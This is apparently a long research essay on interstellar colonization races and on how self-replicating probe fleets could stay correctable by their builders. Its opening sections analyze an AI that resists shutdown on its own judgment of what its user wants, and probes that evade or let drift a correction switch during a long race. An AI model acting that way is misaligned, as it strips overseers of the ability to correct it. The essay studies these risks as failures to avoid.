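The builders might reply that if they ordered the probes to race first and listen later, a probe that ignores a new order is still following their original instructions. Dai raised a related problem with Christiano's version of corrigibility. An AI that acts on what its user would want after careful reflection might conclude that the user would want it to keep running, and then resist the user's actual attempt to shut it down. Christiano answered that a corrigible AI also respects the user's wish to stay in control. A racing probe that ignores home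 for hundreds of thousands of years would struggle to meet that standard, because the people who agreed to the delay will be long dead and their successors may want something else.

How much harm the delay does depends on which part of the probe is wrong. Suppose people at home discover in year 1,000 that they gave the fleet a bad final goal. Probes that listen for corrections receive one in year 1,181, when they have settled about 0.0003% of a flat region 100,000 light-years in radius. Probes that postpone all deference spend about 650,000 years carrying the bad goal across the whole region. But if they only race during that time, they build nothing to serve that goal, and an order at the end of the race could still replace it everywhere. This is the best argument for postponement, and it works as long as every probe hands over control before it acts on the goal.

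Several things could prevent the handover. A capable probe that cares about its final goal has 650,000 years to find a way around an instruction to let others change it. The race doesn't favor lineages that keep the switch working, so the switch could drift like any other trait that doesn't affect speed. The probes must also judge when the race is over, and one that has spent thousands of generations expanding may always decide to reach another dwarf galaxy first. Because the switch operates only once, nobody would learn that it was broken until the fleet already held everything.

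An error in how the probes behave during the race would be worse than an error in their final goal. For example, if they wrongly treat planets with simple life as raw material, they would start doing harm at the first such planet, and a fleet that postpones deference would continue until the race ended.

### Deferring two hundred years after landing

The builders can avoid most of these problems by having each colony switch when its own part in the race is over. This is closer to what Hanson suggested in his reply to Shulman, and it makes the wait much shorter.

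A colony should not switch too early. Hanson argues that bad luck can reverse, so lineages that give up as soon as they fall behind will gradually vanish from the front. The model of luck used earlier, in which chance moves each lineage by about 0.3 hops per generation, gives a rough idea of when a lineage loses little by giving up. A lineage one hop behind an equally fast rival has about a 23% chance of being level or ahead ten generations later. For a lineage five hops behind, the chance is about one in ten thousand, and lower still if the rival's relatives have taken the oases in between.

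In the worked example, the front moves five hops past a stationary colony in about 200 years. If every colony began to defer fully 200 years after it was founded, the colonies still racing would form a ring 30 light-years wide. When the front was 100,000 light-years from home, that ring would hold 0.06% of the settled area. Home could correct the goals of all the colonies inside the ring, if its orders had reached them.

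Such a switch is also tested often, because it operates at every oasis. A parent colony can see whether its offspring have started to answer, and can warn home or later launches if they have not. A fault that appears in one colony in a thousand would show up early in the expansion.

Builders would have to program this behavior, because the race does not produce it. In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists whom a launch has left behind at a depleted oasis want to leave as soon as possible. But his later chapter implies an advantage for those who stay. Hanson expects that long after the wave has passed, the mix of colonists in a region will depend on how much of the leading edge their ancestors held and how often those ancestors left someone behind. If two fleets held equal parts of the edge in a region, and one left caretakers at every oasis while the other left them at one in ten, the first would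 begin with about 91% of the inhabited oases.

If each colony starts deferring to home only after its first 200 years, home still cannot stop the expansion, because the colonies at the edge will have launched their offspring by then. Home can stop it only if the probes obey while they are still expanding.

### A fleet that halts and a fleet that listens

Two kinds of probe obey an authority during the race. The first kind stops whenever it is in doubt and asks the authority what to do. The second never stops on its own, but it keeps a receiver on and carries out any genuine order that arrives.

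Doubts might arise independently in the halting fleet's colonies, so that one colony finds something strange in its star system and stops while its neighbors find nothing unusual and carry on. The stopped colony then counts as one more failed seed in the race, however long it waits. The fleet slows by about 0.02% if one colony in a thousand stops, and by 0.23% if one in a hundred does.

Doubts that strike the whole fleet at once cost much more. Let the fleet stop for H years when its front is r light-years from home, while a rival continues at wave speed w, in light-years per year. The rival gains wH light-years. To settle distant oases that lie at an angle θ inside the halted fleet's border, the rival has to travel about r(1 − cos θ) light-years farther than the halted fleet would. It therefore gets there first wherever

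r(1 − cos θ) < wH.

A fleet that stops once, r light-years from home, to ask a question waits 2r years for the answer. With H = 2r, the distance r cancels, and the rival wins wherever 1 − cos θ is less than 2w. At 0.153 light-years per year, the rival takes 46 degrees from each side of the fleet's frontier. A fleet that held half the frontier keeps about a quarter, whether it stops 100 light-years from home or 10,000. At half the speed of light, the rival takes 90 degrees from each side, and that fleet eventually loses everything.

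The table compares halting with listening. As before, each fleet starts with half of a flat frontier and faces a rival that never defers. The rows for halting leave out the small disadvantage of having a receiver.

| Conduct | Frontier held at 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|
| Listens and never waits | 48% |
| One colony in a thousand halts, independently of the others | 43% |
| One colony in a hundred halts, independently of the others | 29% |
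| The whole fleet halts once, 100 light-years out, and asks parent colonies | 44% |
| The whole fleet halts once, 100 light-years out, and asks home | 24% |
| The whole fleet asks home again at 10,000 light-years | Almost none |

Probes from one fleet are likely to share many of their doubts, because they run the same program. An odd mineral or a strange signal might trouble a single colony, but a doubt about whether the fleet has the right goals would occur to every colony once its reasoning got that far. Home would most want to hear about that doubt, and it is also the one that would stop the whole fleet. Parent colonies could answer it in 12 years, a modest delay, but they run the same program and would probably be just as unsure.

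A fleet that halts when in doubt can therefore match an uncorrigible rival only if its doubts are rare and local, or if somebody nearby can settle them. Halting may still be worthwhile if the people at home expect the fleet's goals to be badly wrong and have no other way to repair them, because a quarter of the frontier under good goals may be worth more than half of it under bad ones. But a fleet that keeps expanding while it listens for corrections usually gives them another way to repair its goals, and it loses much less of the frontier.

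The listening fleet nearly matches its rival without postponing deference, and home has plenty of time to send it orders. By Olson's estimate for light, a signal sent T billion years from now can reach galaxies up to about 16.6 − T billion light-years away. Probes that travel at a fraction v of the speed of light can settle galaxies out to about 16.6v billion light-years. Orders can therefore reach the farthest of these if home sends them within roughly 16.6(1 − v) billion years. At 0.99c that is about 170 million years, far longer than anyone has proposed to spend on moral reflection. Home could launch early, deliberate for a million years and still correct what the probes were building in every galaxy they reached.

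Critics of the listening fleet can object that it gives home little control over the front. Its probes accept correction but never wait for it, so home has to notice every error without being asked. The probes may describe their doubts in their reports, but they act before anyone can answer. A colony 100 light-years out that misunderstands its orders will have launched its offspring long before the answer to its first report arrives. If the colony has built the wrong thing, home can order it to build something else, but home can't restore fuel the colony has burned or local life it has wiped out.

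## How much a race burns and who keeps what is left

A fleet can race first and still serve its builders well only if the race leaves something behind and the fleet owns part of it. These two conditions are separate. A race might use up a billionth of every star system and leave the rest to whoever landed first. Or the probes might consume everything that burns quickly and move on, leaving the remains to anyone who came later.

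### What speed costs

Sandberg approaches the first question through physics. He assumes a civilization that can turn matter completely into energy, and lets it divide a mass R in two. A fraction f becomes probes, and the rest powers their launch. A probe of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the Lorentz factor, which equals 1 at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c. The energy of the probes has to equal the energy available, so

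(γ − 1)fRc² = (1 − f)Rc².

This gives γ = 1/f, and the speed is

v = c√(1 − f²).

The table applies the formula to a trip of 100,000 light-years.

| Share of mass launched as probes | Mass burned per kilogram launched | Speed | Time behind a light signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.15 kg | 0.5c | 100,000 years |
| 50% | 1 kg | 0.866c | 15,500 years |
| 10% | 9 kg | 0.995c | 500 years |
| 1% | 99 kg | 0.99995c | 5 years |
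| 0.1% | 999 kg | 0.9999995c | 18 days |

A fleet that burns 99 kilograms per kilogram of probe instead of 9 arrives about 500 years earlier. The next tenfold increase saves less than five years, because little delay remains. Even that small lead matters if the first fleet to arrive takes everything and the two are otherwise evenly matched.

In the worked example's race of short hops, faster engines gain even less, because colonies spend most of each generation on the ground.

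### Brakes, dust and heat

A probe that has to stop must carry the means to brake. With a perfect photon rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into a beam of light, a probe at γ = 2 (0.866c) has to set out with at least 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and a probe at γ = 10 with 19.9 times. Other engines need far more mass. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket that brakes from half the speed of light starts at about 100 times the mass of its payload, and a fission rocket at over 900,000 times. From 0.866c, the figure for fusion rises to about 64,000. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against interstellar gas, would avoid most of this mass, and on the longest trips cosmic expansion slows the probe without using fuel.

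Close to the speed of light, launching a probe with a perfect launcher and braking it with a perfect photon rocket takes about 2γ² kilograms for each kilogram of payload. Over L light-years, the probe arrives about L/(2γ²) years after a light signal. The mass needed per kilogram of payload is therefore about L divided by the delay in years, so halving the delay doubles the mass.

At γ = 10 the ratio is about 200. The heaviest payload that Armstrong and Sandberg considered was 500 tonnes. Sending one to each of 100 billion stars, with each arriving no more than about 500 years after light would, would take around 10¹⁹ kilograms, or one seven-thousandth of the mass of the Moon. This assumes that every probe survives and the engines waste nothing, but the total is small enough to leave a lot of room for error in both assumptions.

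Dust also limits a probe's speed. Sandberg requires that the energy of an impact stay below the total energy of the probe's chemical bonds, which is about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. He takes a grain of 2.5 micrograms, roughly a tenth of a millimeter across, as a plausible hazard. To survive hitting such a grain, a 30-gram probe cannot exceed 0.13c, while a 10-kilogram probe could travel at 0.97c. Heavier probes can therefore travel faster through dust, but they take more energy to launch. Standard theories of interstellar dust imply few grains that large, but more recent results suggest there may be more, so the frequency of such impacts is uncertain.

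The thin gas between the stars also heats the probe. At γ = 2, the probe's front receives about 46 kilowatts per square meter, about 34 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A one-meter cube reaches 1,800 kelvin, about the melting point of iron, at γ = 12.2. A needle one meter long with a front of one square centimeter doesn't get that hot until γ = 96. At those speeds, the needle would finish a trip of 100,000 light-years about 330 years before the cube. Sandberg notes that these limits apply to ordinary molecular matter and would disappear if someone could build probes from something tougher.

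### Two ways to waste a galaxy

Dust or heat limits a fleet's speed, and fuel beyond what it needs to reach that limit is of little use. Sandberg calculates how large a region the fleet would have to harvest for the energy to reach that speed. The region's radius grows only with the cube root of γ − 1. He considers the Solar System's resources sufficient for γ = 2. Even γ = 100 million, at which light left over from the Big Bang strikes a probe hard enough to create new particles, would require a region only 464 times as wide as γ = 2 does.

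By his formula, the mass of a single solar system is enough to send 54,000 tonnes of probes at γ = 3.7 toward each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. The paper gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but either figure allows for many probes per star. He concludes that settling the universe at high speed uses very little of what the settlers gain.

Sandberg's conclusion has two exceptions. The first is a route so dangerous that colonizers must send a huge number of probes for one to arrive. Because that number grows exponentially with distance, he expects redundancy to use either very little or almost all of the available resources, with few cases in between.

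The second exception is a race between rivals who have both reached the speed limit. Each can still improve its odds by sending more probes, since one of them may have a lucky flight or the other side's probe may fail. If every probe is equally likely to win, a group's chance of winning a star is its share of the probes sent there, and each side has a reason to keep sending more as long as the star is worth more than the extra probes.

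### Kindling and tree trunks

Hanson's wildfire scenario depends on seeds being unable to travel far in a single flight. Each oasis has to supply the resources for the next hop, and he assumes that those resources cannot quickly serve any other purpose. A direct launch uses only the home system's resources for speed, while a race of short hops uses resources from every oasis on the way. The share of the galaxy's resources that gets used up is therefore roughly the share of each oasis's resources that can be used for launches.

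Hanson gives no estimate of that share, which could be minute. Twenty of Freitas's fully fueled REPRO craft have a combined mass of about 214 million tonnes, around a thousandth of the mass of Halley's Comet. A colony that captured all the light of a Sun-like star for 27 years would use about three billionths of the energy the star emits in its lifetime.

But the share of resources burned could also be large if colonists can quickly turn any kind of matter into energy. Sandberg assumes complete conversion because he wants to know what physics allows a mature civilization to launch. The same ability would make resources that are otherwise hard to burn as easy to burn as the rest, so his result depends on colonists having no reason to burn them.

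Their reasons differ in the two models. In some of Sandberg's calculations, the settlers want to shorten the time until their last probe arrives, so they can send slower probes to nearer stars and have them all arrive at once. Even if the farthest probes travel at almost the speed of light, the launch then uses only 73% of the budget as energy, leaving 27% for the probes themselves. Settlers with a rival cannot save energy this way because they have to reach every star first, not just the farthest.

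Hanson's colonists save no resources, because selection has removed those that saved any from the leading edge. When better engines stop helping them, they can still use resources to make their seeds harder or more numerous. A race of only two flights would be too short for selection to produce such colonists, though someone could still build them on purpose.

### An exchange in 2026

Wei Dai debated the 1998 paper with Hanson when it was new. In a 2026 online discussion, he cited it as a reason to think colonization is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to a contest over a fixed prize. If so, a group with good values cannot expect to keep its share of the total simply by copying its rivals, because the total shrinks as they compete.

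Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that burning more resources would win anybody more territory. As he understood it, rivals could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed using a very small fraction of their resources. He added that he had not looked into it seriously and might be completely wrong.

Dai replied with a passage written by a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the passage, the energy needed rises steeply near the speed of light, carrying fuel for braking multiplies it, and Hanson's scenario was therefore "physically accurate". Another participant objected that the passage was not nearly quantitative enough, since adding nines to 0.999c soon stops giving a meaningful advantage. Dai conceded that the passage was inconclusive. The rising energy requirement doesn't show that anyone would find the extra speed worth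 the energy.

Dai then made a different argument in his own words. Rivals who have no use for more speed could still gain by sending more colony ships, or warships to escort them. He illustrated this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend a and b, measured in galaxies, the first player ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

The first term is what the player has left of the old galaxy, and the second is the player's share of the new one. Each player's best choice depends on the other's, and when both spend 0.25 galaxies, neither can gain by changing. Together they burn half of the old galaxy, split the new one, and end up with 0.75 galaxies each. If both had spent almost nothing, they would have had nearly one galaxy each.

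The fraction a/(a + b) is the lottery from Sandberg's second exception, so Dai and Sandberg disagree less than it first seems. Dai models a race whose outcome depends on numbers, and Sandberg had already allowed that such a race could consume any amount of resources. The amount burned depends on how strongly numbers affect the odds. If we replace a and b in the fraction with aʳ and bʳ, each player spends r/4. With r = 0.1, doubling one's fleet barely improves the odds, and each player burns only 5% of its holdings.

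The share of resources burned also depends on the size of the prize. If the two players compete once for a thousand galaxies instead of one, each uses everything it has, but together they burn only one galaxy out of 1,001. If they win galaxies one at a time and use the resources of each to fight over the next, they burn about half of every galaxy but the final one. A race of short hops is therefore far more wasteful than a single large contest, because it consists of many small ones.

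In a further comment, a writer who appears to be Toby Ord said he used to think Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but had lowered his credence to about 30% after looking into it. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost, which might be less than a millionth. He also thought that probes could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave little opportunity for selection, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies. He also didn't see how colonists could quickly use up energy that a star normally releases over billions of years.

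Dai had suggested doing that by feeding matter into small black holes and collecting the radiation they give off. Nobody in the exchange showed whether colonists could build such a device or how fast it would work. Ord concluded that we are quite ignorant about all this and have no strong arguments either way. That seems right about the amount burned, although the calculations above make heavy waste look unlikely where flights are long, safe and few.

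### The colonists who stay

Somebody may come to own whatever the wave leaves. If every colonist cared only about the race, most oases far behind the edge would end up deserted, but Hanson argues that very little has to change for them to fill with life.

A region can still become well developed if launches sometimes fail to use up everything a colony has built. The colonists who remain can give up on the race and develop what the others were too impatient to develop. The whole region develops soon if some colonists stay at every oasis, and a little later if they stay at only a few, because those colonies must first grow enough to send seeds to the deserted oases around them. In the worked example, if colonists stay at every tenth oasis along a lineage, their colonies are 60 light-years apart. Spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, these colonies would fill the gaps in about 300 years.

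The earlier colonists stay at an oasis, the more territory they get. For example, two such colonies might be 30 light-years apart, with deserted oases between them, and both spread at a tenth of the speed of light. If one starts a century before the other, it takes the first 20 light-years and leaves 10. Hanson expects the first occupants to be able to repel invaders indefinitely, so the border may hardly move after that.

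The racers at the edge therefore determine, for a very long time, what kind of colonist lives behind them. Selection barely affects that choice, so Hanson thinks the habits of those who stay could be arbitrary, perhaps depending on some detail of how the colonists' behavior is encoded. Competition within the region might eventually favor some settlers over others, but he leaves that question open.

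The builders of a corrigible fleet could take advantage of this by deliberately designing what Hanson expects to arise by accident. A fleet that left a caretaker with 1% of a colony's resources at every tenth oasis would slow by about 0.02% on average. Against an equally large rival that left no caretakers, it would still hold about 43% of the frontier 100,000 light-years from home. It could hold nearly everything behind the frontier, since its caretakers could spread into the oases that the rival had abandoned. A rival that also left caretakers would take away most of this advantage.

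### Whether the first to settle can hold on

Hanson's picture depends on defense dominance, meaning that holding an occupied oasis takes far fewer resources than capturing it. He assumes this in his chapter without deriving it. His reason is that travel takes so many resources that even a very patient invader would use more than it could gain from the oasis.

The worked example gives a rough idea of the advantage. Only one seed in 20 survives a 6-light-year flight, so an attacker must launch 20 times the force it wants to land. A colony is worth one seed 10 years after landing, 20 seeds after 27 years and 125 after 50. To match it in year 27, an attacker must launch 400 seeds, everything 20 colonies have at launch. In year 50 it needs 2,500 seeds, or the output of 125 colonies. Before year 10, however, a single late seed is worth more than everything the first one has built.

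Whether the attack is worthwhile also depends on how much the race has burned. An oasis with little left that anybody can use isn't worth 400 seeds. But if the race has left nearly all of a star's matter and energy untouched, the oasis may be worth billions of seeds, and a patient attacker with enough colonies might readily use 400 to take it. The less a race burns, the stronger the defenses have to be. A settled colony can also use the untouched resources to arm itself, so an attacker would do best to strike early.

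Another reason Sandberg treats claims as secure is that a species that can turn matter into energy can threaten to scatter its resources rather than let an invader have them. An invader that wants only resources would then have no reason to attack, because it would use up resources attacking and gain nothing. A newly landed seed cannot make this threat because it doesn't yet have the means to destroy much.

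The threat also fails against an invader that only wants a corrigible colony gone, because that invader would be glad to see the colony burn its own oasis. The threat deters only if the invader expects the colony to carry it out. A colony that takes orders from home may be less convincing than one that takes none, because the invader could hope that somebody at home would order it to surrender. The builders could instruct the colony before launch to ignore such an order, but then they couldn't stop it from destroying a star system by mistake.

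Long-range weapons are a more general worry. Hanson allows that they might take few resources to build and be hard to defend against, although they would destroy an oasis rather than capture it. They would therefore be useful for eliminating a competitor but not for taking land. He suggests that seeds and colonies would then try harder to hide and would choose destinations at random. Racers can do this more easily than caretakers, who have to stay where they are and become more visible as they build.

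Joe Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space warfare favors the defender, though he does not claim to know the physics. If defenders have no such advantage, he warns, locusts could force everyone else into an arms race, and nobody could negotiate an end to it because locusts would enjoy building the weapons.

One person who commented on his talk put the chance of defense dominance "in most respects" at perhaps 80%. The same commenter concluded that doing nothing at all about locusts would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. These are one person's estimates, and no model stands behind them. The second number seems to follow from the first if locusts ruin everything when attackers have the advantage and nothing when defenders do. But strong defenses also protect whatever the locusts reach first. If they took half of the frontier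 in a world that favors defenders and everything in one that doesn't, the expected loss would be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%.

The discussion that followed returned to the resources needed to cross space, but it also raised the serious counterargument that the structures that use a star's energy most efficiently may be too big to dodge incoming fire. A colony that gives them up to stay safe would use its star's energy much less efficiently.

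Some weapons would destroy even a well-defended oasis. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Based on what better-informed people had said, the commenter guessed that there was about a 40% chance that somebody in our universe could trigger it. The commenter's definition of defense dominance excludes vacuum decay because nobody gains resources from it.

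### Arriving second, or stopping after landing

How much a corrigible colony loses by arriving second or pausing depends on both how much the race burns and who keeps what is left. In the table, a colony that arrives second reaches an oasis after the race has passed, and one that pauses stops using its oasis while it waits for an authority's decision.

| Share of each oasis burned | Who has the advantage | A colony that arrives second | A colony that pauses |
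|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Defenders | Is shut out where somebody stayed, but finds deserted oases almost intact | Keeps nearly everything, once it has defenses |
| Small | Attackers | Can take rich oases and lose them again | Is a rich and easy target |
| Large | Defenders | Finds slow-growing leftovers that it can keep | Keeps fuel that its neighbors have burned |
| Large | Attackers | Has to fight even for leftovers | Will probably lose the last good fuel in the area |

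The first row is the best case for a corrigible fleet. The fleet can lose the leading edge and still end up with a great deal, provided that its rivals did not leave caretakers. If they did, a fleet that arrives second gets nothing at that oasis, however little the race burned. A fleet that expects to be slower should therefore care less about how wasteful its rivals are than about whether any of them plan to leave caretakers.

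Heavy burning hurts a late colony most if it wants to keep expanding. A colony that only wants to build something lasting, such as a city that will stand for a billion years, can make do with the slow-growing material.

When defenders have the advantage, a colony that pauses loses little of what it already holds, and it may even gain. Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. The argument relies on computation needing less energy as the universe cools. A colony that saves its fuel for ages while it waits for better instructions could then get far more out of it than a neighbor that used its own at once.

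But the builders of a fleet should let each colony secure its oasis before it pauses to decide how to use it. In the worked example, a colony that pauses on the day it lands has no defenses, and one rival seed could take its oasis. If it builds for 27 years first, an attacker needs the output of 20 colonies to match it.

That rule is dangerous when the question is whether to build at all. A probe that finds simple life on a planet ought to ask before it starts mining, but that is when it is weakest and a rival could most easily push it aside. If the system has enough asteroids or comets, the probe could use them to arm itself first and leave the planet alone until the answer arrives. Otherwise, it must either risk harming the life it found or risk losing the oasis to a rival that might not ask.

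## Why coordination would have to come before launch

A colony that stops to ask about simple life risks losing its oasis only because a rival might not stop. If both fleets' builders had given their probes the same rule, neither fleet would fall behind by following it. But the builders would have to agree on the rule before launch, while they could still act against anyone who broke it.

### The crucial era

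Hanson argues that the character of distant colonists depends on how strongly people coordinate during a "crucial era". At one extreme, he imagines a stable central government that keeps all colonists nearly alike for a million years. Each colonist works to stop its neighbors, its descendants and its future self from changing. These colonists would expand slowly if they all wanted to. At the other extreme, nobody coordinates and selection determines what colonists are like.

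The era begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the economy around the Sun is still growing or innovating quickly, later expeditions that are richer and more advanced can overrun anyone who breaks the rules and leaves early. This becomes harder as growth slows. The era ends when enough colonists of different characters are moving away too fast for threats and rewards from the center to affect them.

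How soon a reprisal fleet could catch the defectors depends on how much innovation has increased its speed. Suppose home sends a fleet d years after the defectors left, and the fleet's wave speed is higher than theirs by a fraction g. The fleet catches the defectors' front d(1 + g)/g years after the defectors' launch, if it finds empty oases to rebuild at on the way. The table uses the wave speed from the worked example, a delay of a century and Barlow's density of stars.

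| Later fleet's advantage in speed | Catches up after | Distance from home | Stars within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (the harder seeds) | 290 years | 44 light-years | 1,300 |
| 10% | 1,100 years | 168 light-years | 70,000 |
| 1% | 10,100 years | 1,550 light-years | Tens of millions |
| None | Never | | |

Once the pursuers are ahead, they can take the empty oases without fighting. But to remove the defectors' older settlements, they would have to attack colonies that have had centuries to arm.

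Home also gets richer while it prepares a response. Hanson estimates that the economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, home would be about 100 times as rich after a century. If the doubling time were a thousand years, Hanson's figure for population growth in the farming era, home would be only 7% richer.

Fast growth cannot last long in one star system. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts today and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶, so after 44 doublings, power use would require the Sun's whole output. At 15 years each, those doublings would take about 660 years. Hanson thinks the economy might switch within this century to doubling every two weeks, which would cut that to less than two years. These figures are rough because an economy can grow without using more power, but there could be very little time to negotiate.

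### Two parties and one frontier

Suppose two parties near the Sun can each restrain themselves or race. A party that restrains itself might make its probes ask permission before every irreversible step, while a party that races never waits. The table gives illustrative payoffs in units of useful territory, with the first party's payoff first.

| | Second party restrains itself | Second party races |
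|---|---|---|
| First party restrains itself | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| First party races | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

If the second party holds back, the first gets 80 by racing and 50 by holding back. If the second party races, the first gets 30 by racing and 10 by holding back. Racing pays better in both cases, and the second party faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a party gains at least 20 by racing, however confident it is that the other will hold back.

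Both parties would sign an enforceable agreement to hold back, since each would get 50 instead of 30. Enforcing it requires a penalty larger than the 30 a defector gains by racing alone. Hanson's reprisals could be that penalty. If a reprisal succeeds with probability q, and success leaves the defector with nothing, then racing alone is worth 80(1 − q) on average, which is less than 50 when q is above 37.5%. In this example, the crucial era ends when the chance of a successful reprisal falls below that figure.

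People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate without a court, because each can punish the other next time. But rivals race for any given part of the frontier only once, and the loser may have no later chance to punish the winner.

Suppose the first party values racing for its own sake, like the locusts of the earlier sections, and gets a payoff of 100 whenever it races, however much territory it wins. The second party's payoffs stay the same. If both race, the first gets 100 and the second gets 30. The second party would like the first to hold back, but no bargain can make both better off, because mutual restraint produces only 100 units of territory in total. Even if the second party gave the first its entire share, the first would only break even, and the second would have nothing instead of 30.

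A less extreme party might value territory as before and get an extra 50 from racing. Mutual racing would then give it 80, so it would want at least 80 of the 100 units to hold back. That would leave the other party with 20, which is less than the 30 it gets by racing. The other party could still agree to stand aside in return for a payment, but then the party that enjoys racing would get the frontier.

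### When waiting is cheap

Negotiations take time, and a party that expects to lose territory with each year of delay will not negotiate for long. It can wait without losing territory if its engineers make its probes enough faster in the meantime to offset the delay. By Sandberg's inequality, given earlier, a tiny gain in speed makes up for a year's delay over a billion light-years, but shorter trips need larger gains. To make up for ten years of talks, a probe that would have flown at half the speed of light must be about 0.005% faster over 100,000 light-years, and about 5% faster over 100 light-years.

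A party that waits ten years and gains 5% in speed therefore loses the race to stars within 100 light-years but wins the race to those farther away. By Barlow's count, it gives up about 15,000 stars, or one in seven million of the galaxy's stars if there are 100 billion. But if engineers gain no speed during the talks, a party that waits while its rival launches loses the race to every star, because two equally fast fleets from the same star arrive everywhere in the order they left.

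Sandberg concludes that rival groups might rationally wait until their technology is mature. Waiting would leave plenty of time to negotiate, but the weaker group would know that it would probably lose the eventual race.

### Open races and secret launches

In Sandberg's open race, the group with more resources wins by sending faster probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival. By his formula for speed, if the weaker group's probes can reach a Lorentz factor of 10, those of a group with 20% more mass can reach 12. Over 100,000 light-years, the stronger group's probes would arrive about 155 years earlier.

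The weaker group could send fewer, faster probes to a few desirable stars, but it would need surprise to win them. If the stronger group notices, it can do the same and still win those stars, although it then has to neglect other targets, at least at first. Once both sides' probes reach the speed limit set by dust or heat, extra energy no longer makes them faster. The stronger group can then take the safe destinations and leave its rival the risky ones.

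In Sandberg's example of a successful surprise, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The other group could fly at only 0.55c, so going straight there would take it 361 years. Instead, it first expands into nearby space and gathers resources for a faster flight, arriving after 214 years. This works only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years, because with less time it gains too little speed and with more its rival gets too far ahead.

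Sandberg calls this a major strategic mistake by the first group, which could have claimed the same nearby resources with faster probes. Although the nearby stars are few, giving them up is therefore a much greater loss than it seemed, because whoever takes them can use their resources to travel faster for the rest of the race. He also warns that the strategy can fail if new resources take a long time to put to use. He and Armstrong once estimated that this would take about 40 years. If we simply add those years, the second group arrives after 254 years and loses, though it could still win over longer distances.

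The weaker party can expect to gain little from open competition, but a secret head start might let it gather resources before its rival reacts. Sandberg also concludes that launching early and in secret may be desirable for the weaker party. The advantage could even be permanent if the weaker party's probes settle galaxies that a later launch cannot reach.

The possibility of a secret launch also makes agreement harder. Suppose restraint produces a total of 100 for the two parties to divide, while an open race gives the stronger party 60 and the weaker party nothing. A successful secret launch by the weaker party gives it 80 and the stronger party 10, and a failed one has the same outcome as an open race. If the weaker party believes its launch has a 60% chance of success, it will refuse any deal that gives it less than 48. If the stronger party puts the chance at 10%, it expects 55 without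 a deal and will refuse anything less. No deal can satisfy both, because together they require 103.

If they agreed on the chance, a deal would always be possible, because their demands would never add up to more than 90. But the weaker party cannot easily prove how good its plan is, since revealing the plan to its rival would ruin the plan. Assadi describes the same difficulty with nuclear weapons in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* A state may find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after an attack, because the proof could help its opponent prevent the retaliation.

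Assadi also discusses commitment problems, which arise when parties cannot bind their future selves. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they might split the disputed resources 60/40. But the stronger country could use its share to arm itself and then demand more. A fleet that has taken most of the nearby stars under an agreement is in a similar position, and the promise it made at home gives it no reason to stop.

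### Whether distant colonies could still agree

The founders' failure to agree before launch would matter less if their colonies could reach an agreement afterward. Torres, who writes on existential risk, argued in 2018 that such agreements would fail. In a Nautilus article summarizing the argument, Torres expects colonists to diverge in biology, technology and ideology until they no longer trust or even understand one another. Each group would then arm itself out of caution, and its neighbors would see this as preparation for an attack, a problem international relations theorists call the security dilemma.

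Torres thinks interstellar distances rule out the usual remedy for conflict, a government strong enough to keep the peace. A message to the star Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years away, takes about 20 years. A ship traveling there at a quarter of the speed of light to restore order would take about 80 years, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work. With perhaps billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish, and a peaceful species might strike first because it feared being attacked. Torres concludes that the longer we delay colonizing space, the better.

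The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats all distances alike. Delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, and delays of years or decades among nearby stars resemble those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres describes. Ćirković also expects war between the stars to be rare, because defenders would have a large advantage and an attacker seeking resources could go to billions of undefended stars instead.

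These points count against Torres's prediction of constant war, but they do little to rule out a race. Undefended stars make plunder pointless, but they are also the empty oases that fleets race to reach. The comparison with ancient empires also applies only to the beginning of the expansion. In the worked example, the front passes 20 light-years after about 130 years, and from then on an exchange of messages with home takes more than 40 years. A fleet sent to enforce an agreement would take much longer.

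Ćirković also argues that natural selection produced aggression and territoriality, so minds that are no longer biological should lose them. He thinks those who expect such minds to fight bear the burden of proof. Yet he says that an AI built to maximize spaceships would easily defeat one built to maximize paperclips, and would be far more likely to fill the universe with its values. This is selection for expansion, and it doesn't require the winner to be aggressive.

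Distant colonies can coordinate with their neighbors, as the threads of related colonies do, but an agreement to slow down would have to cover the whole frontier. If the colonists on one stretch refused, they would spread sideways in front of everyone who had agreed. At 100 light-years from home, colonies on opposite sides of the settled region would need 400 years to exchange a proposal and an answer, and the front would advance about 60 light-years in that time.

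### Choosing the future

The race is one example of a more general danger that Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which on his account spread over nearly the whole world without anybody choosing it. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he suggests that a race to colonize space could reshape civilization in a similar way.

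Assadi sees three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, then

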